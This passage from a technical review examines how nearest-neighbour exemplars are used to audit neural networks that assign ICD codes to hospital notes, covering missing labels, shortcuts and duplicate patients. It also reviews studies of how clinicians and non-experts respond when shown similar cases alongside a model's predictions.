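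Six of the ten images retrieved from layer 14 showed blue cars, and Dong and colleagues infer that colour played a secondary role in the classification. The shared colour alone does not establish this, but changing the car's colour and running the network again would test it. Papernot and McDaniel did a similar test of the role of a ball in a photograph by cropping it out.

Other methods with exact explanations also risk explaining a different model. Calculating representer values usually requires retraining the final layer with a penalty on large weights. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (2021), Sui, Wu and Sanner found that the top training images changed with the strength of this penalty. With the penalty fixed, four different test images of the same predicted class had the same top three training images in the same order.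 Those images may explain what the model has learned about the class, but not why it made a particular prediction. Sui and colleagues propose a version that keeps the original final layer and produces different examples for different images.

### Prototypes and human similarity

Prototype networks also decide by similarity, but they compare the query with a small set of typical cases learned in training. A network that assigns hospital codes might have a few prototypes for each code and add up the query's similarities to them. A reviewer then has a short, fixed list of cases to learn, and the similarities determine the score.

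The prototypes may be points in the network's internal space that correspond to no actual case, such as the cluster centres in one version of Su and colleagues' wrapper. Because nobody can read a cluster centre, Su and colleagues show the training examples nearest to it. The reviewer must then work out what these examples have in common, and may choose a different feature from the one the network uses.

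Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, warns that prototypes and nearest neighbours can both mislead when the measure of distance does not match human intuition. This is an observation rather than an experimental result, but Dong and colleagues' images illustrate it. Some of the training images that the deepest layers placed close to the blue car looked quite unlike it, although they also showed wheeled vehicles.

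When a prototype network reports that "this note is similar to that one", the statement can faithfully describe the calculation and still mislead a reviewer. The network may match two notes by their length or headings, while a physician would match them by diagnosis. Ross suggests having people label pairs of notes as similar or dissimilar, then training the network with a penalty when its internal distances don't match their labels. This could bring the two kinds of similarity closer together, but it would produce a new model and require many expert judgements.

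### Keeping the original model

Replacing the final layer is not always possible or desirable. A hospital may have tested and approved a particular network, and a wrapper would need its own tests. Schmaltz and Rasooly keep the network and approximate it with a vote among neighbours. To the objections above, they can reply that the vote closely reproduces the network's predictions and that the two disagree mostly where the network is unreliable.

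This reply shows that the stored examples contain enough information to predict most of the network's outputs. It also gives the auditor a practical warning sign, although any equally accurate second classifier would do the same.

High agreement between the network and the vote does not show that they reach their answers in the same way. When positive cases are rare, high agreement can be partly due to chance. If two unrelated models each flag a random 10% of words as errors, they agree on 82% of all words (0.9² + 0.1²). More importantly, the vote uses the network's own vectors and is fitted to its outputs, so it should agree with the network whether the vectors represent "htn" or the ward heading.

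An auditor can distinguish these two explanations by editing the query. Suppose the network's score is 1.4 and the vote's is 1.3. If deleting the heading lowers both to about −0.5, while deleting "htn" barely changes either, the vote agrees with the network on this small test, and the heading is the likely reason for the prediction. If only the network's score falls, the vote is a poor guide to this prediction, however often the two agree on unedited notes. The auditor should also delete other words of similar length for comparison, because the unfamiliar gap left by a deletion can change the score by itself.

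## When the training labels or the shared features are wrong

An audit can retrieve the right notes and still mislead a reviewer. The four categories depend on what coders recorded, and the distances depend on the features the network learned, either of which can be wrong.

Test document 316, the third note in Schmaltz and Beam's appendix, describes a woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. She was "on coumadin", a brand of the anticoagulant warfarin. The 50-code model predicted five codes for her stay, of which the coders had recorded three:

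| Code | Recorded | Nearest exemplar | Proximity | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401.9, hypertension | yes | true positive | 0.420 | keeps |
| 427.31, atrial fibrillation | yes | true positive | 0.540 | keeps |
| 599.0, urinary tract infection | yes | false positive | 0.367 | rejects |
| 244.9, hypothyroidism | no | true positive | 0.308 | keeps |
| V58.61, long-term use of anticoagulants | no | false positive | 0.394 | rejects |

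The query for V58.61 is the word "on" in "atrial fibrillation on coumadin htn". Its nearest exemplar, a false positive, is the "on" in "a fib on coumadin htn". The nearest true positive has a proximity of 0.327 and almost the same wording, "atrial fibrillation on coumadin". All three notes mention coumadin, but coders recorded V58.61 for only one.

The excerpts suggest that the model may have been right about both notes and that the coders left out the code twice. If so, the audit rejected a correct prediction, although the rejection was right according to the record. The excerpts are only a few words from each note, however, and a doctor may have stopped the drug during either stay. V codes are also supplementary, so some coders may have skipped them.

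The hard rule also rejects the urinary tract infection, which the coders did record. The new note mentions treatment for "an e coli uti", and the false positive exemplar has "an e coli uti treated with levofloxacin". That patient's infection may have cleared up before the hospital stay, or the coders may have forgotten the code. If they forgot it, one missing code in a training note made the rule reject a correct code for the new patient.

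For hypothyroidism, the new note contains the phrase "now hypothyroid after iodine therapy". ICD-9 has separate codes for thyroid conditions caused by treatment, and the coders may have used one of those. Schmaltz and Beam acknowledge that a non-specialist can't always distinguish a peculiarity of ICD-9 from noise in the labels.

If a training note is missing a code, it counts as a false positive instead of a true positive when the model predicted the code, and as a true negative instead of a false negative when it did not. If coders tend to omit a code for a certain wording, they will probably omit it for new notes with that wording too. The audit can then score well on a test against recorded codes while predicting the patient's condition badly.

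### How many codes are missing

Searle and colleagues estimated how often coders in MIMIC-III left out a diagnosis stated in the discharge note. They extracted the list of discharge diagnoses, which 92% of the notes have, and used the program MedCAT to match its terms to the 400 most frequent codes. They compared these matches with the recorded codes. For the ten most frequent codes, between 0% and 35% of occurrences were potentially missing. For hypertension, 16% were potentially missing, or 3,312 cases.

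A program can misread a list, so a qualified coder and a doctoral student checked up to ten matches per code. They judged 87.91% of 1,580 apparently missing codes to be correct. The method probably overlooks many other omissions because it searches only one section of each note. V codes seldom appear in that section, so the method matched few of them and provides little evidence about V58.61.

Suppose coders miss 16 hypertension codes for every 100 they record, and a model finds missed and recorded codes equally often and proposes the code only with good reason. About 14% of its hypertension predictions (16 out of 116) would still count as false positives. For comparison, 23.5% of the 50-code model's predictions on the test notes, across all codes, counted as false positives.

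Searle and colleagues found that the number of apparently missing codes tended to rise with the length of the diagnosis list (a correlation of 0.504), and suggest that coders under time pressure overlook more in complicated cases. Half of Schmaltz and Beam's exemplar vector represents the whole note, so the nearest neighbours of a complicated note may well be other complicated notes with more missing codes than average.

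Recorded codes can also lack support in the text. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had professional coders recode 302 inpatient stays from Mullenbach and colleagues' test set. The coders worked from scratch, then used the old codes to look for codes they had missed. They confirmed only 2,370 of the 5,250 recorded codes (45.1%) and added 1,044 others, about 3.5 per stay.

The original coders were not necessarily wrong more than half the time. Over 37% of the stays lacked notes on operations, which coders need for procedure codes, and those procedures account for a third of the unconfirmed codes. The new coders also worked in ICD-10, whose codes a program then converted to ICD-9, and coding standards may have changed. Cheng and colleagues had no information about the original coding process, so they could not determine how much of the disagreement came from the original coders'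 errors. They mention that *Read, Attend, and Code* (Kim and Ganapathi, 2021) also found low agreement with the original coders, on 508 discharge notes.

The newer MIMIC-IV has a similar problem. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) explains that coders used the patient's full chart, while the public release includes the discharge notes but omits some of the other documents. Many codes therefore have no evidence in the available text. In an audit, such a code can produce a false negative exemplar that doesn't mention the condition, and the reviewer may wrongly blame the model for missing it.

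Sometimes the text allows several codes. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), reviewers checked 100 German tumour diagnoses and concluded that no system could get more than about 70% of the complete codes right. For example, a description of a kidney tumour may not mention whether it is benign or malignant, and the two have different codes. Two training notes with identical wording can then have different codes even though nobody made a mistake.

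Better models and better tests do not remove these problems. In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) retested published coding models under identical conditions and found that several had done badly because of weak settings and poorly sampled training and test sets. Earlier studies had also miscalculated macro F1, and correcting the calculation doubled the score. Schmaltz and Beam used Mullenbach and colleagues' evaluation scripts, so the miscalculation may partly explain their very low macro results. But Edin and colleagues still scored the models against the recorded codes.

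*Code Like Humans* (2025) reports that Edin and colleagues also found that a code's F1 rises with its number of training examples until about 100, then levels off. Having few examples also makes an audit of a rare code fragile. If coders recorded a code in only ten training notes and forgot it in three more, those three can supply the nearest false positive for many queries.

### Predictions on familiar notes

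A network usually does better on its training notes than on new ones, so the exemplar database contains too many true positives and too few errors.

Suppose coders recorded a code in 1,000 training notes, and the model finds 900 of them and wrongly proposes the code for 50 other notes. The database then has 900 true positives and 150 errors, made up of 100 missed codes and 50 wrong predictions. For every 1,000 codes recorded in the test notes, the 50-code model found 586 and made about 180 wrong predictions. A database with this performance would have 586 true positives and about 594 errors, 414 of them missed codes.

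The surplus of true positives makes the nearest one look closer, because there are more to choose from. More seriously, the model would have got some of the 900 true positives wrong if it had not trained on them. When a new note resembles one of these, the reviewer sees a correct prediction even though a warning would be more appropriate. Schmaltz and Beam do not report the model's accuracy on its training notes, so the size of this effect in their results is unknown.

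One correction uses out-of-fold predictions. The auditor divides the training notes into five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. Each model predicts the codes for the part it has not seen, and the auditor uses these predictions to sort the notes into the four categories. The distances must still come from the original model, because five separately trained networks have five different vector spaces. This method has two disadvantages: it requires extra computation, and the stored successes and errors come from similar models rather than the one under review.

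The auditor can avoid this mismatch by filling the database with held-out exemplars, which are labelled notes that the model never trained on. Both the vectors and the predictions then come from that model. But this leaves fewer exemplars. V58.61 occurs in 604 of the 8,066 training notes, so a held-out set as large as the 1,573-note development set would contain only about 120 notes with the code. Schmaltz and Beam think exemplars from data outside the training set might raise accuracy noticeably.

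SDM corrects part of the problem because Schmaltz sets its cut-offs on a calibration set, so they allow for the difference between old and new cases. But the method still counts matches among training examples, which are the ones a reviewer would read.

### Shortcuts that the neighbours share

A network may learn a shortcut, a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it. The neighbour search uses the same network, so it tends to retrieve notes with the same shortcut.

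Suppose again that the model relies on the heading that one ward puts on all its notes. The training data contain 1,000 notes from this ward, 900 of them about patients with hypertension, and the model predicts 401.9 for all 1,000. The database then has 900 true positives and 100 false positives with the heading. If distance depends mostly on the heading, the nearest exemplar for a new note from the ward is a true positive about 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has hypertension.

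On that ward, the audit would seem reliable, because 90% of the accepted predictions would be right. If another ward adopted the heading and only 30% of its patients had hypertension, the audit would still accept about 90% of the predictions, but only 30% of those would be right. Testing on more notes from the first ward could not reveal this drop in accuracy. Testing on MIMIC-III has the same limitation on a larger scale, because all its notes come from one hospital.

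Test document 316 contains a possible, more medical shortcut, since the model might have learned to predict V58.61 from a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation alone. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants for this condition, and all three excerpts for V58.61 mention it as well as coumadin. In the new note, the word "on" stands between the diagnosis and the drug, so its vector covers both, and a reader cannot tell from the three matching excerpts which one matters.

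A reviewer could run the model on the note twice more, once without "coumadin" and once without "atrial fibrillation". The reviewer could also search for training notes that mention atrial fibrillation but no anticoagulant. If the model predicted V58.61 for many of those, it probably relies on the diagnosis, and the close true positive is weak evidence that this patient takes the drug.

### Several notes from one patient

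Ten similar training notes are weaker support for a prediction if they all describe the same patient. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) lists 52,723 documents from 41,126 patients in its version of MIMIC-III, and 122,304 documents from 65,675 patients in the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV. So at least 22% of the documents in the first set and 46% in the second come from a patient with another document in the same set.

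Clinicians also copy text between notes. Searle and colleagues cite earlier findings that 20% to 78% of clinicians duplicate sections of records, and that 75% of the data is redundant on average. If a clinician enters "hypertension" by mistake and others copy it, coders may record 401.9 for every later stay. The database then contains several true positives that all come from one error.

The benchmark splits its data by patient. A hospital that audits new notes against its own archive has no such split, so it needs a rule to exclude the same patient's earlier stays. Even with the split, two or more of Schmaltz and Beam's four exemplars may come from one patient.

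The loss of evidence can be estimated with a standard formula from survey statistics. If n neighbours come in groups of m notes per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of notes in the same group, the effective number of independent neighbours is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 25 neighbours come from five patients, with five notes each and a correlation of 0.8 between notes from the same patient, they are equivalent to about 6 independent neighbours (25 / 4.2). SDM's similarity count would treat them as 25 matches. An auditor can avoid this by allowing only one exemplar per patient and excluding the query patient's other notes. Templates and copied passages can also make different patients' notes nearly identical, so the auditor should check for long runs of shared words.

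### Finding label errors

The disagreements that make an audit misleading can also help clean the data. If the model predicts a code the record lacks, and most of the nearest notes are true positives, the code may have been left out by mistake. A coder can check such notes first instead of reading the whole collection. At Searle and colleagues' assumed rate of five minutes and $3 per note, one coder could check 500 of them in about 42 hours for $1,500.

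Out-of-fold predictions are important here too. A network that has memorised its training labels will not predict hypertension for a training note whose code is missing, so the note counts as a true negative and the error stays hidden. A model that has not trained on the note is more likely to predict the code and reveal the missing label.

Schmaltz reports that SDM efficiently found annotation errors in MMLU-Pro, a carefully curated set of multiple-choice questions for testing language models. The benchmark's curators had missed these errors. This supports using reliability estimates to find bad labels, but exam questions usually have one correct answer, while a hospital stay can have several defensible sets of codes.

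The closest clinical evidence is a check by Searle and colleagues, in which nearly nine out of ten apparent omissions were real. They used MedCAT to search a short list for diagnoses, but a neural network that reads 2,500 words would probably raise more false alarms.

*Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data* (Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues, 2022) uses neighbours in an image network's internal space to sort each class's training cases into four groups. Safe cases lie among others of their class, and border cases lie near the decision boundary. Rare cases form small subgroups, and outliers may be label noise. Distinguishing rare cases from outliers is important for hospital codes, because a correctly coded patient with an unusual disease can also have neighbours with different labels. Automatically deleting outliers could remove the only examples of a rare code.

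Neighbours are also poor at revealing consistent mistakes. If coders forget V58.61 at random, most similar notes still have it, so the exceptions stand out. But if they never record it for patients "on coumadin", the model learns to leave it out too, and its prediction matches the neighbours' labels. Yeh and colleagues successfully used representer values to find wrong labels, but they had flipped those labels themselves, so their test does not show how well such methods find habitual omissions.

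### Checks on a false positive exemplar

Before treating a false positive exemplar as the model's mistake, a reviewer can make the following checks:

1. Read the whole original note. The condition must apply to this patient and this stay, and a clinician must have stated it as more than a possibility. The original also contains the numbers that preprocessing removed.
2. Look at the complete list of recorded codes for a related or more specific one. In the 50-code data, the coders' actual choice may be missing because it is not among the 50.
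3. Consult other parts of the record. For V58.61, the medication data may show whether the patient was taking warfarin. *Inconsistency in UK Biobank event definitions from different data sources* used a similar comparison for blood clots that people had reported themselves but that their medical records lacked. Of these people, 51.2% had a record of anticoagulant use, compared with 18.9% of those with no clot in any source, which suggests that some of the missing clots were real.
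4. Read several more true and false positives from different patients. If coders recorded the code for some and not for others with the same wording, the labels are inconsistent and the single nearest exemplar means little.
5. Delete the shared phrase from the exemplar and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the model may be relying on something else that the two notes share.
6. Ask a second coder to code the note without seeing the stored label or the prediction.

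The last check guards against simply agreeing with the record. Cheng and colleagues' coders coded the notes from scratch and confirmed fewer than half of the old codes. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), annotators of a MIMIC-IV dataset received the recorded codes along with the notes, and for most notes their codes overlapped almost completely with the record. The projects used different notes and had different aims, so the contrast does not measure the effect of seeing the label, but it is a good reason to hide the label.

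If the checks show that the code is missing, the reviewer can correct the database, and the exemplar becomes a true positive for every later query. A reviewer who examines only false positives will add missing codes but never remove unsupported ones, and each correction will raise the model's measured performance. The same checks should therefore also cover a random sample of true positives.

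## What clinicians and other reviewers do with similar examples

Schmaltz and Beam measured how well automatic rules worked with the exemplars, but did not ask coders or clinicians to use the display. Their results therefore don't show whether reviewers who read the four exemplars make better or worse decisions than those who see only the prediction. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people saw similar images with known labels. These studies did not tell people whether the model had been right about the retrieved cases, which is the information that distinguishes the four-way display. People can also often compare images in seconds, while a hospital note can run to 2,500 words.

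The main risk is overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers have to report people's performance separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The medical studies mostly do not do this, but two experiments with non-experts do.

### Similar tissue images for pathologists

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, often to diagnose cancer. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a search tool built for them. The tool compares images by their vectors in a neural network and shows about 15 of the nearest past cases per page, with their diagnoses. Pathologists can refine the search by cropping the new image to one region, picking good examples from the results, or moving a slider to get more or less of a feature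 such as fused glands.

Twelve pathologists each diagnosed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. They used these refinement tools for three images and a plain ranked list for the other three. On a seven-point scale, they rated the usefulness of the examples they found at 4.7 with the tools and 3.7 without, and all twelve preferred the version with the tools. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, but with only 72 diagnoses, the study could have detected only a large difference. It also cannot show whether similar cases help at all, because both versions displayed them.

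One pathologist called a search result "sort of a red herring" because it resembled the new image in a way that did not matter for the diagnosis. When the results were unexpected, some pathologists wondered whether the search had failed or they had missed something. They tested this by removing the feature they suspected and searching again, much as an auditor can delete a word from a note and rerun the model.

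Cai and colleagues warn that picking examples can lead to confirmation bias, although they found no evidence that it made decisions worse. The tool searches with the average of the chosen examples' vectors and ignores the vector of the new image. A pathologist who picks two images of grade 3 cancer will therefore probably get more grade 3 images in the next round, whatever the patient has. Some pathologists nonetheless felt reassured when each round returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind.

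### Similar skin lesions and class probabilities

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) compared showing people similar images with giving them other kinds of support. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven categories. Participants diagnosed each image first without support and then with one kind of support.

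Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the model's probability for each of the seven categories, but did not improve when they saw similar images with known diagnoses. They took an average of 16.5 seconds per answer with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They enlarged fewer of the similar images as the study went on, which suggests that many stopped using them.

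The display showed the four closest images from each category, 28 in all. Because every category had the same number, participants could not tell at a glance which category the model had given the highest probability. The four-way display similarly shows one exemplar of each kind, so a reviewer who ignores the normalised proximities has to work out from the text alone which exemplar matters most.

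Similar images did seem to help in a smaller study by Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*. One experienced dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 skin images. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again while also seeing the six closest labelled images from any category. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The readers corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 correct ones to wrong ones.

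Readers could also treat the labels on the six images as votes. The most common label was correct in 89.2% of cases. Only two of the nine readers did better than that, and the other seven would have improved by copying the most common label. The gain may therefore come largely from the labels and only a little from comparing the images. This could explain much of why Tschandl and colleagues found a different result, since their participants saw the same number of images from every category and so could not count votes.

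Almost 80% of the lesions in Gassner and colleagues' test set were ordinary moles, while the larger study weighted each category equally. The nine readers saw the same images twice, only rotated 180 degrees the second time. There was no control group to show how much a second look alone would have helped.

The most common label was wrong in about 97 of the 900 readings. The readers gave up 20 correct diagnoses, 12 of them for this label. The paper does not report how many of the 97 readings were correct at first, so the rate at which the retrieved images misled the readers is unknown. On a five-point scale, the readers' average confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for correct diagnoses, but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for incorrect ones.

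Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of wrong support, but only with probabilities. For 155 participants, they altered some of the model's outputs so that a random wrong category had the highest probability. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with unaltered probabilities but fell by 6.3 points with altered ones, and experts also did worse with the altered ones. It is unclear whether misleading similar images would lower accuracy as much, particularly if people tend to ignore them.

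### Similar lung scans for radiologists

Radiologists diagnose many lung diseases from patterns on CT scans, and they often consult references because some of these diseases are rare. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (2022), Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues tested a search system for this purpose with four residents and four senior radiologists. The user marks a region of the scan, and the system displays the three most likely patterns, similar past cases, and links to reference pages. Each radiologist read 27 scans without the system and, about a year later, 27 different scans with it.

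After adjustment for other factors, reading time was 31.3% lower with the system. Part of this reduction could be due to practice, since everyone used the system in the second phase. The summary of the paper also reports a trend towards higher accuracy, from 34.7% to 42.2%. But the detailed results show that these two figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist searched for information:

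| Readings | Correct without the system | Correct with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist did not search for information | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
| Radiologist searched for information | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Accuracy rose by five to eight percentage points in both groups but by less than two overall. This can happen without any radiologist becoming more accurate. For example, radiologists might have used the search only for the hardest scans in the first phase, and for scans of medium difficulty as well in the second. The medium scans would then move from the group read without a search to the group read with one, making both groups easier on average. The bottom row, which shows almost no change, is the fairest comparison because radiologists read every scan twice in each phase.

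Two smaller studies report larger gains. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, two residents and one expert were 53.6% accurate with similar cases and 35.7% accurate without them, a difference the study describes only as a trend. With similar cases, they spent 50 seconds less reading each scan but 50 seconds more on research, so they saved no time overall.

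In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices diagnosed 50 scans with accuracies of 18%, 28% and 44%. Two months later, using the system, they reached 84%, 82% and 90%. The system also contained a textbook and let them narrow the possible diseases by clinical information such as smoking, and the gains are too large to attribute to similar images alone. None of the three lung studies separates cases where the retrieved images pointed to the right disease from cases where they did not.

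### Accepting or rejecting a bird species

In an audit, a reviewer judges a prediction that the model has already made. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied this task with pictures of 200 bird species. Sixty people without special training saw a picture, the species a model had predicted, and five training images. They had to accept or reject the prediction.

For 33 participants, all five images showed the predicted species. The other 27 saw the nearest image from each of the five species that the model considered most probable. Each person judged 30 pictures from a pool in which half of the predictions were wrong. These are the percentages of correct decisions:

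| Training images shown | Model right | Model wrong | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the predicted species | 90.99% | 22.28% | 54.55% |
| One from each of five species | 79.78% | 49.31% | 64.58% |

People who saw only the predicted species accepted almost four out of five wrong predictions. When people also saw the rival species, they accepted about half of the wrong predictions, but they rejected 20% of the correct ones instead of 9%.

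Participants who saw rival species rejected over twice as many predictions as the other group, and their rejections were just as reliable. In a balanced set, about 71% of the predictions that each group rejected were wrong. The predictions that participants accepted after seeing rival species were also more often correct (61% versus 54%), so these participants had not just become more suspicious in general.

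But the advantage in overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. On the full set of test pictures, the model was right 88.59% of the time. If people behaved the same way on this set, those who saw only the predicted species would make the correct decision about 83% of the time, and those who saw rival species about 76%. Accepting every prediction would be more accurate than either. With these figures, showing rival species improves overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of the predictions are wrong.

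Schmaltz and Beam's 50-code model was wrong on 23.5% of its predictions, according to the record. About a third of the predictions that the hard rule rejected were wrong, or 42% in the test with all codes. If the results for birds carried over to hospital notes, it would make sense to show opposing examples only for the rejected predictions. A hospital may also consider accepting a wrong code worse than rejecting a right one. If the first mistake counts three times as much, the break-even point falls from 29% to about 12%.

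This calculation assumes that people react the same way when errors are rarer, which the experiment did not test. Like the audit, the task also leaves out the labels the model missed.

### Typical examples instead of the nearest

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked which examples of the predicted class are best to show. Their 98 participants, who were native English speakers, judged a model that read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script chosen because it would be unfamiliar to them. Each person rated 36 predictions, half of them wrong, each shown next to three training examples of the predicted digit.

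One group saw the three nearest neighbours. The other saw three typical examples, which the researchers chose as follows. They took the median value of each pixel over all training images of a digit to make an average image P. They also identified the regions of the image that mattered most to the model's predictions. For each training image N, they then computed

loss = Σ ‖M_i ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where M_i is a mask that keeps only one important region, and the sum runs over seven such regions. The three images with the lowest loss became the explanation. The new image does not appear in the formula, so the method looks for good examples of the class, which need not resemble the query closely. In this respect it is like a prototype network, although it does not change the model's predictions.

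The typical examples were further from the query than the nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92, but they helped people find more mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, people shown typical examples rated the correctness of wrong predictions at 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for those shown nearest neighbours. Ratings of correct predictions were almost equal, at 4.33 and 4.35. People shown typical examples also judged more of the predictions correctly (70% compared with 65%) and took less time per item (12.9 seconds compared with 15.7).

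Suppose a badly written 4 looks like a 7, and the model predicts 7. The nearest 7s in the training set will be those that look most like this 4, perhaps because they are badly written too. The match will seem good, so the reader will accept the prediction. A clearly written 7 makes the difference easier to see. Similarly, a search for the nearest true positive could pick the training note that makes the model's mistake hardest to see.

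The improvement was modest, and participants did not find the typical examples more helpful or trust the system more. Kannada digits are also a favourable case because each has a standard shape. There is no obvious way to average 3,000 hospital notes labelled with hypertension, but an auditor could show a true positive from near the centre of that group as well as the nearest one.

### How similar cases mislead reviewers

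The strongest evidence of harm concerns displays that show only examples of the predicted class. In the bird study, such a display led people to accept most of the wrong predictions. But in Ford and Keane's study, both groups saw only examples of the predicted digit and still rated wrong predictions well below right ones. This may be because six classes of digit are easier to tell apart than 200 kinds of bird.

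The four-way display avoids the simplest form of this problem because it includes a false negative and a true negative. But a true negative is a note without the code under review, and that note may have nothing to do with the most plausible alternative. For the overdose patient, the coders recorded mechanical ventilation but not the insertion of a breathing tube. The most useful counterexample would have been another note in which coders made the same choice, but the display does not select true negatives on that basis.

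People can also mistake a superficial likeness for a clinical one. Cai and colleagues found that a slider set to the maximum for fused glands sometimes retrieved harmless tissue with small dots, which the network had matched to fused glands. The pathologists recognised these images as irrelevant, but less experienced reviewers may not. Even specialists disagree about what counts as similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists scored how closely retrieved chest scans resembled the originals. One gave a score of 4 or 5 to 53.2% of the scans and the other to 76.4%.

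Reviewers may give a single memorable case more weight than the base rate, meaning how often predictions of this kind are right. None of these studies tested this directly, but the four-way display makes it plausible because it shows one exemplar of each kind, however common that kind is. Suppose the 50 training notes nearest to a query are 45 true positives and 5 false positives. The reviewer sees one of each, as they would if the numbers were reversed. If the false positive is striking, such as a mother's hypertension recorded in her son's note, the reviewer may reject a prediction that is probably right. In Schmaltz and Beam's test, even predictions whose nearest exemplar was a false positive were mostly correct.

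A larger group of neighbours gives a better idea of the base rate. Nguyen and colleagues report that a vote among the 20 nearest training images identified 85.46% of the birds correctly. When they instead took the closest image from each probable species and chose the most similar one by the network's vectors, only 60.20% were correct. The skin study by Gassner and colleagues suggests that people can use such a vote, since six labels were enough to correct many of the readers' diagnoses. But it also shows that readers can follow the majority without looking at the images.

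A close match might also discourage a reviewer from looking further. People in the bird study often accepted wrong predictions, which fits this explanation, but they may also have been unable to tell the species apart. The radiologists in the study by Röhrich and colleagues looked things up more often when they had the search system, in 154 of 214 readings compared with 95 of 216 without it. In 108 of those 154 readings, however, they consulted only the system, so they did not necessarily seek an independent opinion. Fast decisions are not necessarily careless either, since the people who saw typical Kannada digits decided faster than the others and made fewer mistakes.

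Reviewers may also ignore the exemplars, a danger that receives less attention. If exemplars take three times as long to read as a probability, reviewers may soon skip them, as many participants in the large dermatology study appear to have done. The exemplars would then neither mislead anyone nor prevent any errors.

### Choosing what to display

Examples from opposing classes helped non-experts reject wrong predictions of bird species, but 28 images from seven categories did not help clinicians diagnose skin lesions. The number of images may have mattered, since five fit comfortably on a screen and 28 do not. Seeing that a picture does not match the predicted species is also easier than choosing among seven diagnoses, and the clinicians already knew what the seven kinds of lesion look like. People auditing hospital codes make a yes-or-no decision, as in the bird task, but their expertise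 is closer to that of the clinicians.

In the dermatology study, showing probabilities improved diagnosis but showing similar images did not. This is a reason to display a calibrated probability first, with the exemplars as supporting material. Probabilities also carry a risk, because participants usually moved to the category the model ranked highest, especially when its probability was far above that of their own choice. Tschandl and colleagues did not show probabilities and similar images together, so they could not test whether a poor match would have made people doubt a high but wrong probability.

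Showing the distance to each retrieved case could warn reviewers about unfamiliar inputs. Cai and colleagues included a plot of distances, coloured by diagnosis, among their tools, but did not test its effect separately. The other studies did not show people distances. It is therefore unknown whether a reviewer would notice that all four exemplars for a COVID-19 note are unusually far from it, or what display would make this clear.

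An auditor could also ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the exemplars. Participants in both dermatology studies worked in this order, but neither study included a group that saw the support immediately, so the effect of the order is unclear. The altered probabilities lowered accuracy even though participants had already made their own diagnoses.

A first judgement also shows where the reviewer needs help. Tschandl and colleagues estimated confidence from how quickly people answered. The most experienced participants gained 13.4 percentage points from the probabilities when they were unsure of their diagnosis, and nothing when they were confident. The least experienced tended to accept contradictory advice even when they had been confident. Overall, they changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for experts. An experienced coder could therefore reasonably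 skip the exemplars when the code is obvious from the note. A beginner's confidence is a less reliable guide, so it would be safer for a second coder to check any decision that the exemplars changed.
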